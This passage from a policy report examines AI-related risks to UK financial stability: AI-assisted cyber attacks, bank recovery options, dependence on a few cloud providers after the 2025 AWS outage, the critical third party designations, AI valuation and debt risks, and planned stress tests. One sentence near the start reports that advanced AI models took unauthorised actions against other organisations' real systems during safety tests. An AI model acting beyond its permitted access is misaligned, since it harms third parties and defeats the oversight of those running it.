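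Financial firms also do not always follow good security practice. The Bank of England's 2025 review of its staged attacks on firms found unpatched systems and passwords kept in spreadsheets. Good practice is the best available defence against AI-assisted attacks, but it includes patching quickly, which adds to the risk of outages from faulty repairs.

Martin reports that advanced AI models have also taken unauthorised actions against other organisations' real systems, without a criminal directing them, during safety tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute. These incidents make it harder to dismiss simulation results as purely artificial, but they do not show that a model could defeat a bank's security team.

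The evidence by early December fits the FPC's alternative scenario better than the other two. AI's abilities were spreading too quickly for the best case, but basic defences were still stopping most of the attacks that the NCSC saw, which would be surprising in the worst case.

### Attack against defence

The Bank and the FCA found that 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risk over the next two years, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). This figure is the firms' own forecast, and it groups firms that expect a high impact with those that expect a moderate one, which may only be planning to hire more security staff. Cyber risk was already a leading concern before the newest models appeared, since 82% of respondents to the Bank's survey of systemic risks in the first half of 2026 put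 a cyber attack among their top five risks.

It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The Bank said the same in July, according to teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*.

Attackers need only one weakness they can exploit. If a bank has 1,000 weaknesses and repairs 99% of them in time, ten are left. Attackers can also keep trying after many failures, and they don't have to worry about breaking the bank's systems. The bank has to test each repair, because a bad one could stop its customers' payments.

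Defenders have some lasting advantages. A bank can have an AI model examine the bank's code and network plans, which outsiders have to guess at. A software maker's repair protects every customer who installs it, and attackers then have to find another weakness. If AI eventually finds most of the serious mistakes in old software, there will be fewer easy targets, as long as new software doesn't add mistakes faster than people and models remove them.

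The transition is probably the most dangerous period. AI has already made weaknesses easier to find, but many banks still run on old systems that they can't change quickly. Firms that can update their systems fast may end up safer than before, while slower firms will be easier targets.

Many smaller firms buy most of their software from outside, so they have fewer systems of their own to repair, but they have fewer security specialists and less money to install suppliers' fixes quickly. The FPC thought this might strengthen the case for shared defences. It welcomed work by GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, on a plan for a national system that would use AI to defend against attacks at machine speed.

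In July the Bank also set up the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, where the regulators, the Treasury, the NCSC and financial institutions with access to advanced models exchange information about new threats and about using AI for defence. Sharing this is useful because a weakness that one bank finds in common software may be present at all the others. But firms without access to advanced models probably need the help most, as do the small suppliers that matter in the FPC's alternative scenario. The forum will do less for the system as a whole if its members don't share what they learn more widely.

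The regulators still rely mainly on guidance. In November they published practices for dealing with the shorter time between the discovery of a weakness and an attack. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes these practices as non-binding. The regulators also opened a consultation on cyber risk, which runs until 26 February 2027. Its proposals would explain existing requirements without adding rules. The Bank plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 CORST, and the authorities planned to rehearse their own response in December 2026.

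### Recovering when defences fail

No bank can count on repairing every weakness in time, so the Bank of England is also considering whether firms should be able to recover from worse attacks than they currently plan for. The July report and Bailey's letter both mention two options for systems that support the most important services.

A "bare metal rebuild" means starting again from empty machines. A bank can recover from an ordinary fault by restarting its systems or restoring last night's backup, but after a serious attack it may not know which programs the intruder altered or whether the backup contains the same hidden changes. It would therefore install clean copies of the software on blank computers with no connection to the damaged network, then load data it has checked. Before reconnecting, it would have to repair the weakness that let the attacker in, or it could be attacked the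 same way again.

Rebuilding gives the bank a system it has good reason to trust, but could take days. A bank with thousands of connected programs may find it hard to rebuild even the essential ones within the FPC's end-of-day limit for payments. It could also lose recent transactions. If the last clean copy of its accounts is from Monday night and the attack comes on Wednesday afternoon, staff have to reconstruct almost two days of payments from other banks' records. If many firms have to rebuild in the same week, they will compete for the same engineers and suppliers.

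A stand-in facility would cover some of that gap by providing a minimum service while the main system is down. Card networks already do something like this on a small scale, as they can approve a purchase for a bank that doesn't respond, within limits the bank has set. A larger facility might hold a recent copy of account balances and let customers withdraw £100 a day, receive wages and pay essential bills, but not apply for a loan or trade shares.

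Someone would have to choose those limits in advance. A business can't pay its staff if they are too low, and customers can spend money they no longer have if they are too high, because the copied balances are out of date. If two million customers each spent £50 more than they had in their accounts, the bank would have unintentionally lent them £100 million, which it would have to get back after the main system returned.

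The stand-in would also have to use different software from the main system, at least in the parts an attacker could reach. Otherwise, an attacker could use one weakness to disable both. Using different software makes the stand-in more expensive to build and maintain, though the bank hopes never to use it. Several banks could share the cost of a single facility, and Bailey wrote that the Bank of England would consider whether more recovery work should take place across the industry. But a shared facility would be an attractive target, and if it failed during an attack on several banks, they would all lose their stand-in at once.

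## Dependence on a few cloud and AI providers

When many financial firms buy a service from the same few suppliers, one supplier's failure can stop all of them at once, a danger known as concentration risk. A criminal attack or an ordinary fault can cause such a failure. The risk can grow even if every firm chooses sensibly, because the supplier with the best record attracts the most customers.

### Cloud providers and model providers

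A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and the software that manages them. An AI model provider develops models, such as the ones behind chatbots, and charges customers to use them. The models usually run on a cloud provider's computers. Anthropic, for example, rents computers from Amazon and Google, so a bank that uses Anthropic's models could lose its AI tools if Amazon or Google had a fault, even if the bank had no contract with either. Google and Microsoft both rent out computers and develop models.

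A bank that buys a fraud checker, a customer chatbot and a coding tool from three companies may depend on a single AI or cloud provider without knowing it. One bad update could affect all three products if they use the same model, and even if their models differ, a data-centre failure could stop them all if they run on the same cloud.

Cloud failures are usually obvious because a service stops working, but an AI model can stay online and give worse answers after an update, and a bank using it may not notice for weeks.

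The Bank of England and the FCA asked financial firms about their AI suppliers in a 2024 survey. Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024) reports that the top three providers in each category accounted for 73% of the cloud providers firms named, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers. Dame Meg Hillier later told a minister that three companies provide 73% of cloud services in the UK, but the survey covered AI in financial firms, not the whole UK cloud market. The figures suggest that models were less concentrated than cloud services in 2024, before generative AI became the most common kind of AI in finance.

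Wraight reports that outside suppliers' share of firms' AI systems more than doubled between 2022 and 2026, from 17%. In the latest survey, 40% of respondents rated their dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years. More than half had difficulty applying their usual model checks to models they bought from outside.

### The outage of 20 October 2025

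At 7.48am UK time on a Monday, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), began having problems at its data centres in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the system that maintains the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on.

Computers find one another through the domain name system (DNS), which turns names into numerical addresses. At AWS, one program regularly writes a new list of addresses, and a second program installs it. Amazon runs three copies of the second program in case one breaks. That day one copy was unusually slow and installed an old list over a newer one. It had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but the check was out of date by the time it installed the list. Another copy, which was clearing away old lists, then deleted the one just installed. This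 left the database with no address, and the automatic system could not repair the damage.

Engineers found the problem within an hour and restored the address by 10.25am, but the disruption continued. To start new virtual servers, AWS needs an up-to-date registration for each physical machine, and it could not renew these without the database. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many registrations at once that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited new requests, restarted parts of the system and renewed the registrations by 1.28pm.

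A backlog of network settings then made some healthy servers look faulty, and another automatic system took them out of use. Amazon says the main disruption ended at 10.20pm, about 14 and a half hours after it began.

Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, so the harm to each customer depended on which other services it relied on. Customers with copies of their database in other regions could still use those copies. But for about an hour and a half, customers anywhere in the world who used one type of login could not run queries on Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, because that login relied on a system in Virginia.

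In the UK, an AWS outage left customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland without online services for several hours, according to the IET's *MPs question resilience of UK banking systems after AWS failure*. All three brands belong to Lloyds Banking Group, so they are weaker evidence that the outage spread across banking than three separate banks would be. Financial Institutions News' *Treasury responds to criticism over delays in designating critical third parties* reports that the outage affected data services at the London Stock Exchange Group. The outage also affected HMRC, the UK tax authority.

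Microsoft had an outage the following week, and NatWest was reportedly among the organisations affected, according to PublicTechnology. A bank that had moved everything to Microsoft after Amazon's outage would still have been exposed to this one.

Ordinary automation caused the Amazon outage, with no AI involved. A government minister, Lord Leong, told the House of Lords the next day that there was no evidence of malicious activity (Parallel Parliament, *Amazon Web Services Debate*, 2025). A bank can therefore have a serious concentration problem without using any AI. AI adds to the problem when a bank moves more of its work onto the same few clouds, or when its staff can no longer do that work without the model.

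### How a supplier becomes a critical third party

Each bank is responsible for its own suppliers, but it sees only its own contracts. In a hypothetical example, 30 banks use one cloud provider, and each plans to move to the same second provider in an emergency. Each bank would need 1,000 computers, and the second provider keeps 10,000 spare. Any one bank's plan would work, but if all 30 moved at once, 20 of them would have no computers to use. Someone has to add up the banks' plans, and the second provider has to disclose its spare capacity.

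The FPC has monitored this kind of risk since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw those suppliers more directly. Parliament created the critical third party (CTP) regime in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, and the regulators consulted on detailed rules that December. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that, in the 62 responses, suppliers wanted to limit their costs, while financial firms wanted suppliers to share more information and be more accountable.

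The regulators' final rules, published in November 2024, took effect on 1 January 2025. But they apply to a supplier only after HM Treasury designates it, so they applied to no suppliers for more than 18 months.

HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) explains that, by law, the department may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. It must consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and how many firms use them and of what kind. The number of customers is not decisive, so a supplier with only a dozen could pass the test if they handle most of the country's payments.

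The usual process has four steps:

1. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA recommend a supplier to HM Treasury.
2. If HM Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the supplier, which usually has three months to respond. HM Treasury must also consult the regulators.
3. HM Treasury weighs the evidence and generally decides within another three months.
4. If it decides to designate, it tells the supplier which services count as material and makes regulations naming the company. Neither House of Parliament debates or votes on them.

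HM Treasury can also remove a designation, normally on the regulators' advice.

### What a designated supplier must do

A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the broad principles that bind financial firms. It must also identify and manage risks to its critical services and communicate openly with the regulators and its financial customers, especially during a major incident.

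Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists more specific duties. The supplier has to assess its own compliance, report incidents in stages and test its services against scenarios. The regulators can also call for a review by a "skilled person", an outside expert who examines the supplier and reports to them. If a supplier breaks the rules, the regulators can investigate it, criticise it publicly or impose conditions on its services to financial firms.

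Scenario testing means checking whether the supplier could keep a service running, or restore it in time, after a severe failure. Before Amazon's outage, a test that made the database unavailable for three hours and then restored it might have revealed that nobody had a procedure for renewing the registrations. Amazon said afterwards that it was building additional tests of that recovery process. Testing would have been less likely to catch the original fault, which depended on the exact timing of two programs.

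These tests assess the supplier. A cloud company might prove it can restore its servers in 14 hours, which would be too slow for a bank that has to complete payments by the end of the day. So the bank also has to test its own fallback. In October 2026, the industry rehearsed a cloud failure together.

### Nine months of pressure

In September 2025, before the outage, the Treasury Committee asked AI and cloud companies how designation would affect them. AWS and Google Cloud both replied that they expected to be designated, as the MP Bobby Dean later pointed out.

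Hillier wrote to Lucy Rigby, the Economic Secretary, on the day of the outage. According to Computer Weekly (2025), she asked why HM Treasury had not designated AWS when it had been able to since January. Rigby confirmed in her reply that the Treasury had not yet designated any company.

MPs questioned Rigby and her officials on 4 November. According to the Treasury Committee transcript, HM Treasury official James Fairburn said the designation process began with a recommendation from the regulators, and he agreed when Dame Harriett Baldwin asked whether this meant HM Treasury could not initiate it. Hillier later said that nothing in the Act prevented HM Treasury from acting first, and Fairburn said officials should check. HM Treasury's 2024 guidance supports Hillier, as it says designation is possible without a recommendation.

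HM Treasury could therefore have moved sooner, though it would have had less evidence about which services mattered most. Fairburn argued more convincingly that the regulators supervise the firms that use these suppliers and know what those firms depend on. Rigby told MPs that she expected some designations within a year.

In its April reply to the committee's report, HM Treasury said only that it expected to make its first decisions by the end of 2026, the committee's deadline for designations. It could still decide against designating a company, and it would not name the companies it was considering. Bruce (2026) reports in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* that the committee criticised HM Treasury for not committing to bring the major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the deadline. Hillier complained that HM Treasury's powers were "sitting unused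 while we remain vulnerable".

She had good reason to complain about the delay, because the rules had been in force for 15 months and two of the obvious candidates were expecting designation. The secrecy is easier to defend, because naming a company could affect its share price and would look unfair while HM Treasury was still supposed to be considering the company's objections.

### Who is on the list

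On 10 July HM Treasury announced its first four designations of critical third parties, which took effect on 13 July. In a letter to the committee, Rigby's successor, Rachel Blake, described the four as the largest cloud providers to UK finance. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a second group followed on 17 November.

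| Company designated | Announced | Main service to finance |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | 10 July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | 10 July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | 10 July 2026 | Cloud computing |
| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | 10 July 2026 | Cloud computing and databases |
| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | 17 November 2026 | Aladdin, a system for managing investments |
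| Bloomberg L.P. | 17 November 2026 | Market data and trading tools |
| Bottomline Technologies Limited | 17 November 2026 | Payment software |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | 17 November 2026 | Trade processing |
| Form3 UK Limited | 17 November 2026 | Payment processing |

None of the nine is mainly an AI model company, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. HM Treasury met the committee's demand on cloud providers more than five months early. Whether it also met the demand on AI providers depends partly on whether Google and Microsoft, both major AI developers, count as AI providers.

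But designating a company brings only its systemic services to the financial sector under oversight, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, which does not list those services. Oversight could therefore cover Google's data storage but not its Gemini models. Without a list, the committee's demand on AI is at best partly met.

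There is little evidence that the committee's report caused the July designations. HM Treasury expects the process to take about six months, so work on the 10 July designations had probably started by 10 January, ten days before the report came out. Rigby had also told MPs the previous autumn to expect designations. The committee's earlier letters and questions, or the outage, may have sped up the process.

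By the same calculation, the November cases would have started in May, after the report and the April criticism, so the committee could have had more influence on their timing. But the five companies in those cases supply investment systems, market data and payment technology, and the committee had asked for AI and cloud providers.

### Should AI developers be next?

Hillier welcomed the July designations and said the committee would now look at how the regulators used their powers. She added that "there may come a time" when the government has to consider designating specific AI firms, according to HSF Kramer, a law firm. Her wording was softer than the committee's demand in January, when it gave HM Treasury until December to act.

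The legal test probably explains some of the caution. If a popular model went offline for a day in late 2026, programmers at many banks would work more slowly and customers would wait longer for service. Payments would mostly continue, since few firms let AI agents initiate them. An AI developer may already serve enough financial firms to matter, but it is less clear that essential services would stop without it.

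Banks can also buy some developers' models through a designated cloud company. If the cloud company runs its own copy, the model may stay available when the developer's service fails. But a flaw in the model itself would be in every copy. The CTP regime may not help much with such flaws, because it deals with the resilience of services. Regulators could ask how an AI developer tests an update before releasing it, but rules about disruption would be a poor fit for a model that stays available but often gives wrong answers.

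The case for designating AI developers could quickly become stronger. The FCA's Mills Review expects much of the critical infrastructure of financial services to run on AI by 2030, HSF Kramer reports. The review also recommended closer coordination between the CTP regime and the rules on firms' own resilience. From 18 March 2027, financial firms will have to give regulators more information about operational incidents and their use of outside suppliers, which should help regulators identify AI companies that have become hard to replace. Because designation takes six months, the process needs to start before a failure makes the case obvious.

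HM Treasury still intends to designate only a small number of suppliers. The EU named 19 in November 2025 under its own digital resilience law, so the UK started later and has a shorter list. But each extra company takes up supervisors' time, and a longer list could mean they examine Amazon less thoroughly.

### What designation leaves unchanged

Designating a supplier as a critical third party does not reduce banks' dependence on it. UK banks relied on Amazon, Google and Microsoft as much on 14 July as they had a week earlier. A failure at a supplier under oversight could still affect many firms. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) quotes the regulator's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, as warning that when thousands of firms share a supplier, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system".

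The regime's defenders can reply that it aims to make failures rarer and shorter. Spreading the same work across twenty small clouds might mean more failures, because small companies have less money for security and spare equipment, though each failure would affect fewer banks. For most services, that could be worse overall. For payments, a bank may want to accept the extra cost and complexity of running on two clouds at once, as Form3 says it does. The regulators can press suppliers to make such arrangements work, but the CTP rules do not require banks to use them.

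Wraight reports that the trade body techUK argued in November that UK finance does not need to own its technology if it has enough control and choice. techUK's members include technology companies, which have an obvious interest in that conclusion. The argument is also incomplete, because a choice of three clouds does not help a bank that would need two years to switch.

The regime's narrow scope is another weakness. When Dean asked about tax data held abroad, an HM Treasury official told him that the regime was for services to financial firms and not directly relevant to HMRC. Yet a business that cannot file its taxes or reach its suppliers may miss a loan payment, so disruption outside finance can also harm banks. Parliament gave these powers to financial regulators, who are poorly placed to supervise cloud services for hospitals and tax offices. A repair that Amazon makes for banks may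 also protect its other customers, because many of them use the same systems.

The narrow scope need not stop regulators from examining the systems behind the services that banks buy. Even a bank unaware of DynamoDB could have lost a service that relied on it. A supplier has to manage the risks to its critical services, which should include faults in its internal systems, wherever they are. Rigby told MPs that HM Treasury can designate companies based anywhere in the world.

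Banks might also mistake designation for official approval. Blake wrote that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services (Beyond the Vote, *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026). The FCA likewise distinguishes designation from authorisation, the permission a bank needs to do business. But most firms already rely on suppliers' assurances for AI systems they don't understand well, and their purchasing managers might give more weight to the Bank of England's oversight than to any disclaimer. Supervisors can counter this by asking each bank what it would do if its designated supplier failed tomorrow, since the bank is still responsible for planning for such a failure.

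## A fall in the price of AI companies

The Treasury Committee wanted firms to be ready for "AI-driven market shocks". Its report concerns AI that financial firms use, such as trading agents that might all sell at once. But such a shock could also happen without any bank or fund using AI, if investors lost faith in the companies that build AI or in companies whose products AI may replace.

Bad news about AI tends to hurt the companies that build it, but progress in AI can also hurt some of them, as well as the companies it may replace. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a reasoning model that seemed to need less computing power than investors had assumed, and shares in many of the companies that supply AI developers fell. *All chips in!* (2025), a Bank of England staff analysis, uses the episode to show how quickly investors can change their minds.

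### From share prices to lending

A fall in share prices does limited damage to the financial system if the owners bought the shares with their own money. They are poorer and may spend less, but they have no lender to repay. The dot-com crash of 2000 contributed to only a mild recession in the US.

Debt makes a fall more dangerous, partly because it forces people to sell. Some exchange-traded funds, whose units trade like shares, borrow to double their investors' gains and losses. Such a fund might have $100 of investors' money, borrow another $100 and hold $200 of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the holding is worth $180, and $80 of it belongs to the investors. To hold twice that amount again, the fund has to sell $20 of shares while the price is falling. Hedge funds also borrow to buy shares, and a fund that loses money on them may sell government bonds to repay its lenders.

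The AI companies' own debts can spread the losses further. Suppose a data-centre company has a $1 billion loan at 6% interest and earns $80 million a year after its other costs, enough to pay the $60 million of interest. If the loan comes due after lenders have raised their rates to 9.5%, the interest on a new loan would be $95 million a year, which the company can't afford. The lender can seize the data centre, but its value has fallen because investors expect less demand for AI. If it sells for $700 million, the lender loses $300 million.

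The lender might be a private credit fund, which raises money from investors and lends it directly to companies. If this fund had borrowed half of the $1 billion from a bank, its investors would bear the whole $300 million loss, or 60% of their money. The bank would get its money back, but would probably lend less to such funds afterwards.

A British manufacturer with no connection to AI could then have trouble borrowing. On a £20 million loan, an extra 3.5 percentage points of interest costs £700,000 a year, and the firm might cancel an expansion or cut jobs to pay it. The Edge Singapore reports that the Bank warned in December 2025 that a sharp fall in share prices could also reduce UK household wealth.

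These losses might take years to appear. Most of the debt behind AI investment so far runs for more than ten years, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 report, so many borrowers would not need a new loan during a short panic. But a data centre that can't support the latest chips may lose its tenants long before it has repaid its debt.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a technology company invests in a customer, which uses the money to buy the technology company's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit, and owns a stake in the developer that it values at $10 billion. Yet no money has come in from anyone else, and the chipmaker has $4 billion less cash than before.

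The deal may still be a good one. If businesses pay the developer enough to use its models, the stake is worth $10 billion or more and the chipmaker's profit is real. Manufacturers in many industries also help customers pay for their products.

If too few businesses pay, the chipmaker has to write off its stake, which turns the $6 billion profit into a $4 billion loss. It also loses the developer's orders for the following year. Shareholders may lose far more. If they had valued the chipmaker at 30 times its annual profit and expected the $6 billion every year, the developer accounted for $180 billion of its market value.

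Guarantees can bring still more of the loss back to the chipmaker. A data-centre owner might borrow $15 billion to house the developer's chips, and the lenders might agree only because the chipmaker has promised to cover the rent if the developer can't. If the developer failed, the chipmaker would lose its investment and its customer just as it had to start paying the rent. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank has raised concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's role in backing other companies in the AI supply chain.

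The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) notes that circular deals also make it harder to judge real demand for AI. An investor who sees the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion can't easily tell whether demand has grown or the chipmaker has funded the purchases itself.

### The Bank's assessments over a year

In December 2025 the FPC judged that the prices of many risky assets were "materially stretched", particularly those of technology companies focused on AI. US share prices were close to their highest, relative to profits, since the dot-com bubble. The Bank of England's report that month cites industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The FPC expected this borrowing to make a fall in prices more dangerous because lenders would share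 the losses.

By July 2026 the five largest cloud companies were borrowing much faster. They owed only 3% of outstanding US investment-grade corporate debt (debt that rating agencies consider fairly safe) at the end of 2025, but accounted for more than 15% of new issues in the first months of 2026. Forecasts of their investment in 2028 had risen from under $600 billion to over $1 trillion in about seven months. AI companies made up around half of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, up from a quarter in 2022. Hedge funds' borrowing from banks to hold shares had risen by about 40% in a year, to a record.

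Bank staff also estimated how a crash might affect the UK. In their scenario, investors decide that AI will be less productive and profitable than they had thought. US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive credit accounts for about half of that fall and lower share prices for about 36%, so a forecast based only on the stock market would miss most of the fall in output.

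The FPC judged that the economic effects were no worse than those UK banks had already withstood in the 2024 and 2025 tests. The 2025 test included a 5% fall in output. The FPC also thought that a fall in share prices alone was unlikely to threaten UK financial stability directly. But in the scenario, the markets for US and UK government bonds kept working well, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been worse if they had not.

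In the autumn, the Bank estimated that about $450 billion of AI-related debt had been issued worldwide by early September, more than double the total for all of 2025 (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*).

The FPC's next full assessment came on 26 November. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that the hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and around 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. The earlier 15% was a share of the US market only, so the 8% does not mean that their share had halved since July. The $305 billion is smaller than the autumn figure because it excludes other kinds of debt and other borrowers, such as chipmakers and data-centre operators. With their bonds included, the industry was borrowing more than the UK government.

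The Bank also estimated that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments came to just over $4 trillion. An off-balance-sheet commitment is a promise that a company doesn't count as debt in its accounts, such as a guarantee or an agreement to rent a data centre that another company has borrowed to build. The $4 trillion is what the hyperscalers have to pay if AI earns less than they expect, not a forecast of their losses or the amount they have borrowed. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) quotes the FPC's description of the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

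Some lenders had already become cautious. Faisal reports that unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, a data-centre operator, were trading at about 74 cents on the dollar, and that Citi and JPMorgan were reportedly trying to sell some of their AI-related loans. Selling a loan moves the risk from the bank to the buyer, which may be a fund that regulators know less about.

### When AI succeeds and lenders lose

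In early 2026 software shares fell as investors wondered whether new AI models would replace products that businesses pay for. The Bank's July report treats this fall as an example of how progress in AI can cause losses in other industries. A company that sells accounting software by subscription, for instance, may be profitable today but lose its customers if an AI agent can do the same work for less.

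Private lenders are exposed because they have lent heavily to software companies. Steady subscription income made these companies look like safe borrowers, even though many own few buildings or machines that a lender could sell. If a software company borrowed six times its annual profit and AI halves that profit, its debt rises to 12 times its profit. The company may keep paying interest for a while but find nobody willing to refinance the loan when it comes due.

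By July the prices of software companies' loans and of some listed private credit funds reflected these worries. Investors in several US funds open to wealthy individuals asked for their money back, and some of the funds limited withdrawals. Such funds typically pay out no more than 5% of their value each quarter, so if investors ask for 10%, each gets half of what they requested. The limit keeps the fund from having to sell its loans quickly and cheaply, but it gives investors a reason to ask before others do. The FPC judged that the effect on UK financial stability had been limited so far.

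A lender to both data centres and software companies could lose money whether AI fails or succeeds. If AI disappoints, the data centres may be unable to repay. If AI does very well, the software companies may struggle to repay, and the data centres will still pay only the agreed interest. The lender therefore can't offset losses on one company with large gains on another, as a shareholder could.

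### Could the prices be right?

In October 2025 investors were typically paying $31 for each dollar of profit they expected an AI-related company to make over the next year, compared with $19 across the S&P 500. Fast growth could justify the higher price. If the company's profit grows by 25% a year for three years, today's price is only about 16 times the profit it will then be making. Bank staff cite work at the Bank of Italy that found the valuations of AI companies justifiable if the expected growth arrives. The staff also thought the prices could prove too low if AI transforms the economy as some of its developers predict.

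Slower growth can lower the share price even while profits rise. If the same company's profit grows by only 5% a year for three years, and investors then pay the ordinary $19 for each dollar of profit, the share price falls by about 29% over that period.

Profits had so far supported the optimists' case, and good results helped AI shares rise in the first half of 2026. Most hyperscalers also had high credit ratings and little debt for their size. In early November Bailey, the Bank's Governor, said that AI investment was helping UK activity hold up better than expected, but he warned that investors might be paying for gains that come late or never (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026)).

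AI could also succeed while many of its investors lose money. Bailey told the BBC that everybody was "currently priced to be a winner", and recalled that Netscape was a leader in the early internet before it disappeared. The internet changed the economy, but that did not help investors who had bought Netscape at its peak.

Markets had a partial test in November 2026. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week, and hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing. Prices then partly recovered, and the Bank found little effect on other markets. This is good evidence that the system can absorb a sharp fall in shares, but weaker evidence about a long slump, in which companies would have to replace their loans while lenders were still losing money.

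UK banks are well placed to cope, since they have plenty of capital and UK share indices contain few AI companies. But the FPC was calm in July partly because AI companies had entered the year with fairly little debt, and they have borrowed heavily since. The Bank is also lowering the capital that large UK banks must hold. Radar Digital reports that the Bank's changes during 2026 will cut the requirement by about half a percentage point of risk-weighted assets, or at least £8 billion. The Bank does not link this to AI, and banks will lose protection only if they reduce the capital they actually hold.

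Some households are also less able to absorb a shock. In November the Bank expected around 6.5 million households to face higher mortgage payments over the next three years, typically by £100 a month, according to now Finance's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). The AI boom may be adding to such costs even without a crash, because the Bank thinks the scale of AI-related borrowing could be pushing up interest rates worldwide.

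### Why ordinary stress tests suit this shock

The Bank already has most of the tools to test how banks would cope with a fall in the value of AI companies. A capital test starts with assumptions about share prices, interest rates, unemployment and output, and a crash in AI shares would affect all of them. Past crashes give some idea of how large the changes could be. Banks can then look up which companies they have lent to and estimate how many would default. Unlike a test of trading agents, this doesn't require anyone to predict how an AI system will behave.

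In a system-wide exercise, the Bank of England can ask which other assets hedge funds would sell if they lost money on AI shares, and who would buy those assets, as it did for bonds in its first exercise. Its second exercise, on private markets, includes losses connected with AI.

The stress test's designers would still have to change some assumptions. A bank might set separate limits on lending to technology companies and electricity companies because it assumes they rarely get into trouble together. If both now depend on the same data centres, one cancelled project could hurt both groups of borrowers. The Bank of England's July report urges financial firms to check for such links.

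Finding all the loans may be the hardest part of a stress test. A bank could truthfully report £200 million of loans to AI companies while also lending £800 million to private funds that finance data centres. A test that counted only the direct loans would miss four-fifths of the bank's exposure. The bank itself might not know what the funds had done with its money.

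## The tests the authorities have run or planned since the report

Between January and early December 2026, the Bank of England started or announced several exercises that involve AI. Most are about cyber attacks. One includes a fall in the value of AI companies, and another puts AI agents in a simulated market. None is known to test how a financial firm's own AI systems would behave in a market crisis.

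### What the Bank promised in April

In her reply to the Treasury Committee, dated 1 April 2026, Sarah Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable for understanding AI and described three kinds of work: scenario analysis, AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests, and simulations of trading agents. She set no date for any of them.

In scenario analysis, Bank staff work out a range of ways AI could affect the economy and financial markets. Firms don't have to take part. The July estimate that a crash in AI shares would lower UK output by 2.2 percentage points appears to come from this work.

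Breeden wrote that the analysis would help the Bank's wider stress tests cover a broad range of AI outcomes. It may not lead to a new test, because Bank staff could conclude that the 2025 capital test, which assumed a deeper recession, already covered an AI crash. They might be right about losses on ordinary loans, but the 2025 test can't show whether AI agents would sell faster than human managers, because nobody asked the banks about agents.

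The cyber work has moved fastest. On 1 April the Bank of England was "working to incorporate" AI scenarios into its tests, and Anthropic released Mythos the same month. Central Banking's *Agentic AI’s ‘step change’ poses systemic cyber risks* reports that by the end of June Breeden wanted supervisors to stress-test disruption at several firms at once. In its July report the Bank added failures that spread through shared technology suppliers, and asked whether existing arrangements would suffice if AI left less time to contain an attack. In November it named a test and the year for it.

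For the third kind of work, Breeden's letter mentions only simulation methods, which the Bank is developing with international counterparts. Computer Weekly described this work as a plan to test AI agents in financial trading markets, which could suggest that the agents will make real trades.

### What the FCA promised

The committee also addressed its recommendation to the FCA, which replied separately. The published summaries of that reply mention no commitment to run or join an AI stress test. According to Wiles, the FCA pointed to its coordination with the Bank on system-wide and operational risks. Regulation Tomorrow adds that the FCA thought AI's effect on cyber resilience needed a system-wide response, and that it was exploring new ways to contribute. The FCA's firmest promise was to publish examples of good practice, which it did in October.

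The FCA can easily keep a promise to explore, whatever the result. It may have assumed that the Bank would lead any test of the whole system, as it did in the first SWES, with help from the FCA and the Pensions Regulator. That would be sensible, because the Bank has the experience and can lend to markets in a crisis.

But the FCA regulates most hedge funds and asset managers. If the Bank asked a hedge fund to run its trading agent through a simulated crisis and the fund refused, the Bank would probably need the FCA's help. The FCA would therefore help more by stating clearly that it would take part in such a test than by running another test of its own.

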